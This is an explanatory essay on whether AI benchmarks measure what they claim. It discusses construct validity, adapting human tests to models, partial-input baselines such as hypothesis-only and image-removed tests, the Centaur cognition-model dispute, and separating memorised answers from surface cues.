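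The evaluator then takes a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score and compares it with other scores across many models. The reasoning score should rise with working memory scores (a convergent check) and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores (a discriminant check). If either check fails, the benchmark may be bad, or a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. The evaluator can't tell which from the mismatch alone, a difficulty philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine learning researchers have only recently begun to validate their tests.

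Freiesleben objects to Borsboom's causal account because nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Research on the inner workings of networks has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. A defender of the account could answer that this research may yet find mechanisms for broader abilities, or accept that if nothing inside a model corresponds to reasoning, no benchmark measures its reasoning. Freiesleben finds the second answer too restrictive, since talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

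Freiesleben criticises the Messick and Kane account for making validity cover so many questions, including ethical ones, that it gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, so the two accounts may be complementary. Freiesleben also grants that Messick and Kane's questions will matter more once people argue about the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

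Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size" seems right, though, when the aim is to tell a capacity from a shortcut. If a reasoning benchmark and a memory benchmark contain the same cue, their scores will rise together, just as the nomological network predicts. Benchmarks can also correlate because bigger models with more training data do better on all of them. Theories of human abilities also predict that most abilities will correlate, so the convergent check can succeed for the wrong reason. Changing only the cue would distinguish a capacity from a shortcut, and an evaluator can run this causal test without first deciding whether reasoning "exists" in a neural network.

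### Tests made for people

Freiesleben starts from a theory of human abilities partly so that "reasoning" keeps its ordinary meaning. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that human tests themselves do not carry over to models. They point out that a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

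Their argument rests on how psychologists build a test. They try out questions on a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and fit a model in which

answer to a question = baseline + loading × trait + noise.

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, for example extraversion. A test can compare two groups only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that members of both groups with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers. If the loadings differ between people and language models, equal scores don't indicate equal amounts of the trait. According to Sühr and colleagues, earlier work found that language models' answers to personality questionnaires don't vary in the same patterns as people's.

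A simple answer bias can give a model human-looking personality scores. Suppose half the extraversion questions describe an outgoing person and half a reserved one, and a model answers 4 out of 5 ("agree") to everything. Scoring reverses the answers about the reserved person, turning those 4s into 2s, so the average is 3. In one human sample, the averages for the different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Researchers have seen this pattern in models trained to follow instructions. Sühr and colleagues quote Meehl, who wanted experiments to put a theory in "grave danger" of failing if it is false. Comparing a model's average with the human average falls far short of that standard, because a model with no personality can get a similar average by agreeing with everything.

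Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they add that rankings are stable across tests only when the models were trained on the same data, so a comparison between a model and people on one test may not hold on another. They also raise a practical problem that affects Freiesleben's proposal: checking loadings or correlations takes a large sample of models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many are versions of a few pretrained ones.

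The argument is convincing against inferring a human-like trait from a human-like score, but less so as a reason to stop using human tests. A question written for people can still be informative when the evaluator has controlled for competing explanations, though anyone who adapts a test should check what new cues the adaptation adds. In Mitchell's experiment, the models received coloured-grid puzzles as text, with a number for each colour. One of Google's Gemini models described a rule based on numerical properties of those codes, which people looking at the colours could not have used.

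### Helpers and hinderers

Psychologists have argued for almost twenty years over one experiment with infants, who can't explain their choices. Mitchell recommends the dispute as a model for AI research.

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed 6- and 10-month-olds a wooden circle with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two, most chose the helper. To test whether the infants just liked upward movement, the experimenters repeated the scenes with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Infants showed no preference between the character that pushed the block up and the one that pushed it down. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

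Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed a confound that this control had not removed. The climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, but never bounced after being hindered. They reasoned that if infants judge behaviour, they should choose the helper regardless of when the climber bounces, whereas if they like bouncing, they should choose whichever character was paired with it. The infants chose the character paired with bouncing.

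Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that the new scenes also differed in the climber's eyes. In the original, the eyes pointed up the hill, but in Scarf's version the pupils were loose and often pointed down, so infants might not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top. Hamlin (2015) tested this in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, first with both groups' videos and then with new ones that varied the bouncing and the eyes separately.

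| Experiment | Climber bounces | Climber's eyes | Infants choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | after help | loose | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | after hindrance | loose | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | after both | loose | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, original 2007 videos | after help | fixed uphill | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, Scarf's videos | after help | loose | 9 of 24 |
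| Hamlin, new videos | never | fixed uphill | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, new videos | after help | loose | 12 of 25 |

Hamlin's new videos were conflict items for the bouncing explanation, which failed on both. Infants preferred the helper when there was no bouncing, and showed no preference when there was bouncing but no uphill gaze. They also watched the no-bounce videos for longer, which might have been another explanation for their preference, but how long an infant watched did not predict its choice.

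Neither explanation fits every row. If infants who can't see a goal choose based on the bounce instead, infants in Hamlin's laboratory should have preferred the helper in Scarf's own videos, but they didn't. The groups were also small. Guessing would give 12 or more out of 16 about 4% of the time.

Larger studies then cast doubt on the original effect. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), which used detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. These infants were older than those in the original study and watched animations. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication in 37 laboratories that also found no significant preference. Mitchell calls it a strong negative result for the original hypothesis.

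The researchers who organised it are more cautious. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, including Hamlin, say it is hard to tell whether the result reflects the infants' abilities, the hill test or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A bigger sample gives a more precise estimate of what infants do in the test, but it can't establish what reaching for the helper means.

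The latest evidence comes from a different scene, in which one character returns a lost ball and another takes it away. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that infants looked more at the character that returned the ball. They also cite pooled analyses of the published studies, including failed replications, that still show an overall preference for helpers. The general claim about infants may therefore be true even if the hill test does not support it.

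Each infant in the hill experiments saw only one version of the scenes, so every comparison was between different infants, and often between different laboratories. Sühr and colleagues point out that with language models, researchers can alter a single feature of an item and give both versions to the same model. This removes the differences between test-takers, but the altered item can still introduce a new cue, as the loose pupils in Scarf's experiment may have done.

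## Checking whether part of the input gives the answer away

Pfungst used blinders to hide the cue from Hans while still asking the question. In a partial-input baseline, an evaluator does the reverse, deleting the part of each item that the answer should depend on and keeping the rest. If a model still does much better than chance, either the rest contains a cue or the model has memorized the items.

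### Judging a hypothesis without its premise

The best-known early results come from natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues later gave to BERT. Researchers call the first sentence the premise and the second the hypothesis. The hypothesis alone should not determine the answer. For example, "Nobody is making music" contradicts a premise about a man playing the guitar, but it follows from one about a silent, empty hall.

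Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It gave the right label for 67% of the items in SNLI, a large dataset whose premises are photo captions, and for about 53% in MultiNLI. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%. The cues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. They often used negation to write contradictions, and replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal", to write sentences that were definitely true. They tended to write sentences that might be true by adding details missing from the caption, such as a purpose.

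Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also tested a model that saw only the hypothesis, using ten datasets. On six of them, the model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

These results show that cues were available, but not how much ordinary models, which saw both sentences, relied on them. Gururangan and colleagues tested such models on the items their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. One of the best networks of the time scored about 87% on SNLI as a whole and 73% on those items. The drop suggests that it used some of the same cues, but it must also have used the premise, because the cues had led the classifier to the wrong answer on those items.

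Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. They edited the context in 600 items and found that RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, could depart from the answer that the rest of the item suggested, even though its training data were full of such cues.

### Running the baseline

1. Decide what to remove. The rest should be too little for anyone to work out the answer as intended. In the letter puzzles, the evaluator would delete the example (abc to abd) and keep pqrs and the answer options.
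2. Choose a model. One option is to train a new model on stripped training items. The other is to give stripped items to the model under evaluation, without further training.
3. Score that model on stripped versions of the same test items that the full test uses.
4. Compare the result with chance, with the score from always giving the most common answer, and with the score on complete items.

Training a new model on the remaining text shows how well that text predicts the answer when training rewards the use of any cue. The result depends on the model chosen, since a small classifier may miss a cue that a larger network would find. Prompting the model under evaluation with the same text shows how well that model answers without the missing part. However, its score can include memorised answers, and it may refuse to answer or behave oddly because the incomplete item is unlike its training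 data.

A score slightly above chance may be luck. On 1,000 four-option questions, random guessing scores between 22% and 28% about 95% of the time, so a score of 30% would be hard to explain by luck.

### The word "not" in a test of arguments

In 2019 a partial-input baseline helped overturn an impressive result. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

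Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on this task. Its best run reached 77%, compared with about 80% for people without training in the task. They doubted that BERT understood arguments nearly as well as people, so they looked for words that gave the answer away, and described each with two measures:

- Coverage is the share of all items in which the word appears in one warrant but not in the other, so that a model could choose by it.
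- Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is the right one.

With two options, a word is useful if its productivity is above 50%. The word "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Of 100 typical items, 64 would have "not" in just one of the two warrants, and that warrant would be right in about 39 of them. Someone who chose the warrant with "not" and guessed on the remaining 36 items would score about 57%.

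That is well short of 77%, so "not" can't be the whole explanation. But when Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run reached 71%, so the warrants must have contained other cues. Adding only the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding only the claim raised it to 73%.

They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so every word in the warrants has a productivity of exactly 50%. BERT's best run on the balanced data scored 53%, and the average run scored 50%.

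So BERT had not learned to connect reasons with claims, at least from a training set of about 1,200 original items. Niven and Kao tested only BERT and some older networks, so their result is not evidence about how well a 2026 language model follows an argument.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with their images and 60% without. It has kept 60/80, or 75%, of its accuracy. But it would have scored 25% by guessing, and guessing does not need the images. Chance-corrected retention is the share of the above-chance accuracy that survives:

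retention = (partial-input accuracy − chance) / (full-input accuracy − chance)

Here that is (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 64%.

The formula follows from assuming that the test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance, so k is (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). In the example, k is 73% with the images and 47% without them, and 47/73 is again 64%.

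Correcting for chance matters most when there are few answer options. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with images and 50% without them keeps 63% of its accuracy, even though 50% is what guessing would achieve. Its chance-corrected retention is zero. If one answer is correct more often than the others, its frequency should replace chance as the baseline.

Retention is unreliable when the full score is close to chance. A model that scores 30% on complete four-option questions and 28% on stripped ones has a retention of 60%, but with 1,000 questions the sampling error is large enough that the true figure could be close to zero or above 100%.

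### Answering questions about missing images

In the Stanford study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four leading models that accept images, all released in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has questions from 30 academic subjects, Video-MMMU and Video-MME have questions about videos, and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine.

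Each model got the same prompts with and without the images, and the prompts did not mention when the images were missing. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

Those percentages are plain ratios, not corrected for chance. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions answered correctly without images, which makes the correction possible. They describe MMMU-Pro as having four options per question and the other two benchmarks as having five.

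| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Plain ratio | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
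| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%, which is still high for benchmarks meant to measure vision. Asadi and colleagues report that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. After the correction, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM or MicroVQA. Gemini 3 Pro also had the best scores with images and the lowest retention on all three benchmarks, so the images probably contributed more to its success than to that of the other two models. It may also just have declined to answer more often when the image was missing.

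The models could have answered without the images in several ways. A patient's age and symptoms can make one diagnosis much more likely than the others, and inferring it from them takes sound medical knowledge but no vision. The wrong options may be easy to spot. The models may also have seen the questions in training. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which is consistent with the model having either memorised items or learned the benchmark's patterns. A partial-input baseline can't distinguish between these explanations, and separating the use of cues from memorisation requires tests that alter the items.

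#### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only baseline. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from a benchmark called ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its pretraining data is unlikely to include the test questions.

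The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so they could not have learned its patterns. The text-only model's score shows that a model trained on ReXVQA can get many answers right from the wording alone. Beating radiologists on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. But the score does not show that the leading models used the same patterns, since they may not have had the text-only model's training.

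#### Telling the model that the image is missing

To find questions that don't need an image, test builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The model was less accurate on all three when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, removing the image without telling the model gave a higher score in 23 subjects, a lower score in 5 and the same score in 2.

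They suggest that when the prompt implies an image is present, the model works in a different mode and picks up patterns it does not use when guessing. Accuracy alone can't establish that, and probing the network's internal activations would be a better test. The instruction to guess also asked for a reason, which might have changed the answers in other ways. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator who uses only the "please guess" version may underestimate how much the text gives away.

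Models don't reliably detect a missing image. Asadi and colleagues wrote another 200 questions about images that did not exist. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of ninety-eight people when asked to estimate the size of a crowd. A model's description of an image is therefore weak evidence that it used the image.

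#### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

The study proposes a remedy called B-Clean. It first tests all the models being compared on the questions without their images, and removes every question that at least one model answers correctly. It then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and also removes the questions that model can answer.

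Without the optional step, B-Clean removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro. It would also remove many questions from a benchmark with no cues. If three models guess independently, at least one of them is right on 49% of questions with five options (1 − 0.8³) and 58% of questions with four. Asking each question several times with the options reordered, and removing only those that a model gets right every time, would keep most of the questions that were answered correctly by luck.

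Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image. A model that ignored images and always repeated its text-based answer would score 0% on them, not 20%. This selection makes scores on the cleaned benchmark look worse than they should. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance.

Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part. They note that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places and ended one or two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The clearest change was on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

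### Centaur and the missing instructions

Removing part of the input is also central to a dispute over whether a language model can simulate people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, which they said can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They fine-tuned Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and often its outcome. Centaur's task is to predict the next choice.

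The score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the choice the person made, so lower is better. On participants held back from training, Centaur averaged 0.44, or a typical probability of about 64% for the person's choice. Llama without the fine-tuning averaged 0.58, or about 56%. Models that psychologists designed for the particular experiments averaged 0.56, or about 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

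However, people's choices also follow patterns that don't depend on the task. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever the key does. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argued that much of Centaur's advantage over psychologists' models comes from such patterns. Centaur beat those models even when the prompt described no task. In other experiments, it did worse than those models once the earlier choices were removed.

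Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran three tests on four of the experiments. They deleted the instructions, kept only the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with one telling the model to always answer J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models in all four experiments when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and in two when only the choices remained. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

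In all four experiments, Centaur still did significantly better with the complete input than with any altered version. It was therefore using at least some of what Liu and Ding removed, though they suggest the complete prompts may have helped partly because they resembled its training data.

Their other results are less damaging than they sound. A model can still work out the task after the instructions are deleted. In one experiment, participants decided which trees to plant in two gardens, and the remaining text still described each tree, the choice and the points it earned. The result of adding an order to answer J is hard to interpret, because the transcript that followed showed a person who kept pressing other keys. A good predictor of that person should have ignored the order.

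The psychologists' models were also a weak baseline. Liu and Ding chose the four experiments where Centaur's lead over those models was largest. In the gardening experiment, the psychologists' model had a negative log-likelihood of 0.91, where lower is better. Giving each of the two options 50% would have scored 0.69, so a model could beat the psychologists' model and still do worse than chance.

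#### A wider test with smaller models

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, compared altered prompts with chance instead. They fine-tuned smaller models on Centaur's training data and tested eight of them, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, on 27 experiments. For log-likelihoods, retention is

(chance score − score on altered prompt) / (chance score − score on complete prompt),

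where the chance score is ln k for k options. As before, 1 means that nothing is lost and 0 means chance.

| What the model sees | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to the list of possible actions, and details of what the participant saw and won replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| The list of possible actions and the earlier choices only | −0.26 |

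The small loss from removing instructions agrees with Liu and Ding. But replacing the details eliminated almost everything that remained, which counts against the theory that such models mostly extend a pattern of key presses. Oh and Gobet found that the earlier choices were enough in the two experiments Xie and Zhu had examined, where successive trials were connected, but not on average across the 27. The original critics' results may therefore be correct for the experiments they examined but misleading about the rest.

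A model that lacked information could score zero by spreading its probability evenly, so a negative score means that it confidently predicted the wrong choices. Giving 10% to the choice a person made brings a penalty of 2.30, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two options. The altered prompts looked unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so some of the loss may come from their strangeness. Training a new model on the choices alone, as Gururangan and colleagues did with hypotheses, would give a fairer estimate of how much the choices predict. The averages also come from the smaller models, not from Centaur.

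#### Replies and other evidence

Centaur's makers do not seem to have answered the critics directly. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the makers had not responded to its questions by publication. The same article quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the critics have shifted the burden of proof but have not refuted the wider programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with the full context.

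*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Binz, Akata and colleagues, contains the closest thing to a reply. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did on tasks that were not in its training data, with an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against the idea that Centaur only memorised its 160 experiments, but weaker evidence against the idea that it extends patterns of choices, because people probably repeat themselves in new experiments too.

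A better test of that idea is to have the model produce a whole series of choices by itself, with no human choices to extend. Musslick (2025) warns that a model can predict the next response well and still fail at this. The original *Nature* paper included three such simulations. In one, a game with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and both explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. These simulations are some evidence against the simplest shortcut, but they cover only three kinds of experiment.

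Even a model that uses all the right information may not work as people do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that language models with no special training on one of the experiments could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur when they had a description of the experiment's structure. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks basic human limitations and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Oh and Gobet largely accept the general point and propose using such models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, while leaving the explanation to other theories.

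### Cues that no single part contains

A dataset can contain cues even when a partial-input baseline fails. Suppose that every premise and every hypothesis in a dataset carries a stray star or dot, and that the hypothesis follows exactly when the two marks match. Stars and dots are equally common under each label, so a model that sees only one of the sentences can do no better than chance. A model that sees both can get every item right by comparing the marks and ignoring the words.

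Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with patterns that no partial-input model could detect. They then looked for similar patterns in SNLI, where earlier work had classed some items as hard because the hypothesis alone did not give away the answer. When they gave a hypothesis-only model some trivial information about the premise, it solved 15% of these items.

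A hypothesis-only baseline would also miss the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues tested on BERT, because a model needs both sentences to apply it. Similarly, removing the images from a visual test can reveal cues in the questions, but it can't show whether a model relies on an irrelevant part of the image, such as the metal token that identified a hospital in the pneumonia scans.

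## Separating memorised answers, surface cues and general rules

When a model correctly answers questions about images it can't see, it may have memorised the questions, or their wording may contain a cue. These two explanations predict success on different items. Memory helps only with items that were in the training data or had close copies there, while a cue helps with every item that contains it, including new ones. An old public benchmark rarely separates the two, because the model may have seen every item and the cues may appear throughout. An evaluator therefore needs to compare seen items with unseen ones, and items that contain the cue with items that don't.

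Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, made both comparisons for natural language inference, the task with premises and hypotheses.

### Sentences without nouns

Earlier studies deleted every noun from MultiNLI and found that networks fine-tuned on the dataset still got most items right, although people found many of the stripped items difficult or impossible. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment with eight language models, four of which they downloaded (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and four of which they used over the internet (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). They did not test the strongest late-2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

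ANLI, a dataset from 2020, served as a contrast. It has fewer cues because its writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled strong models. Without nouns, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The 72% came from RoBERTa, an older fine-tuned network included as a reference. Size made little difference. OLMo 3 kept 68% on MultiNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

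Raw accuracy would have been misleading here, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items once the nouns were removed. By that measure, it kept only 22% of its performance. Wherever a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for a constant preference for one answer by subtracting each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest. With this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its performance.

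### Looking for the items in the training data

Memorisation could explain the contrast if the models had seen more of MultiNLI than of ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

- They hid one word of an item and had Qwen3.8-27B guess it. The model was right 43–70% of the time on sentence-pair tasks, which looks like memory until one notices that the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and MultiNLI did not stand out from ANLI.
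- They measured how improbable a model found the least likely words of each item, since text from its training data should surprise it less. For the larger OLMo 3, the most familiar items came from the first two of ANLI's three rounds. Qwen showed no such pattern.
- They searched OLMo's training data, which is public, for exact runs of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words). They found the premises of 72% and 71% of items in ANLI's first two rounds, compared with 21% in MultiNLI. Long hypotheses turned up only 1–4% of the time in either dataset.

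The premises in ANLI's early rounds come from Wikipedia, so OLMo was probably trained on the source articles rather than on the benchmark. The models still did worst on ANLI, even though its text overlapped more with their training data.

A direct comparison of seen and unseen items led to the same conclusion. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether removing or shuffling words hurt performance less on items whose premise was in the training data than on the rest. They made 80 comparisons, covering four downloaded models, four datasets (MultiNLI and the three rounds of ANLI) and five ways of altering the text. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven of them, compared with about four expected by chance. The differences went in both directions and averaged less than one point.

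These checks are evidence against memorisation, but they do not rule it out. A premise alone does not reveal the answer, and the search found too few hypotheses for a separate comparison. The search covered OLMo 2's training data, which is only a rough guide to what Qwen and Muse Glimmer were trained on, and it would have missed a paraphrased copy of the benchmark.

### New items with and without the cues

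The best evidence comes from 368 items that none of the models can have seen, because the premises came from Wikipedia articles and news summaries written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 items, they followed the instructions given to MultiNLI's writers and saw examples from that dataset. For another 148, they were told to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items were pairs of sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the items whose labels matched those answers.

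The new MultiNLI-style items contained the old cues. A simple classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses got 65.5% of these items right without seeing the premise, compared with 41.9% of the items written to avoid cues. If the models' robustness came from memory, it should have vanished on both sets, whereas robustness based on cues should have survived on the MultiNLI-style items. The table gives each model's retention in per cent.

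| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MultiNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MultiNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
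| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items. When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed in all seven models tested. The second change deletes function words such as "not" and "no", which are MultiNLI's strongest cues. The first result alone could mean that the MultiNLI-style items were easier to guess from any fragments, but then the models should have kept more of their performance on them both times.

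Results on MultiNLI fit this explanation. Adding the adverbs (including "not" and "never") back to the nouns and verbs raised the four downloaded models' retention by 19 to 24 points on MultiNLI but by only 1 to 5 on ANLI.

The new sets are small, most items had a single annotator, and the cue-free hypotheses were also longer. For DeepSeek, the difference without nouns was only four points. The agreement across models is more convincing than any one row. The models had learned MultiNLI's cues, but this doesn't show that they can't draw the inferences, because they also scored 93–98% on complete cue-free items.

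Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), whereas every other system had a gap of at least 13 points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because they tested only one such model, on 400 items per task, and without answer scores they could not correct for answer bias. DeepSeek's results show how much that correction can matter. On the new items, Grok behaved like the other models, losing less where the simple classifier had been right. Reasoning may therefore have made Grok less dependent on cues, but they still affected its answers.

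A model can also answer a question correctly from facts it has already learned, without having memorised the item or using a cue in its wording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested models on 1,519 yes-or-no biomedical questions from the BioASQ benchmark, each with passages of evidence. Five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, although a classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. The models had probably learned the biology, which is a real ability but a different one from reading the evidence.

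### New numbers and new problems

Researchers usually test for memorisation in mathematics by changing a familiar problem or writing new ones like it. Much of the debate has concerned GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem identified the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. Two language models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

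Some 2024 models, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests that memorisation contributed to the gap. But the leading models dropped little or not at all. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6%, solved over half of the new problems, so it had probably memorised some of the answers but could also do some of the arithmetic.

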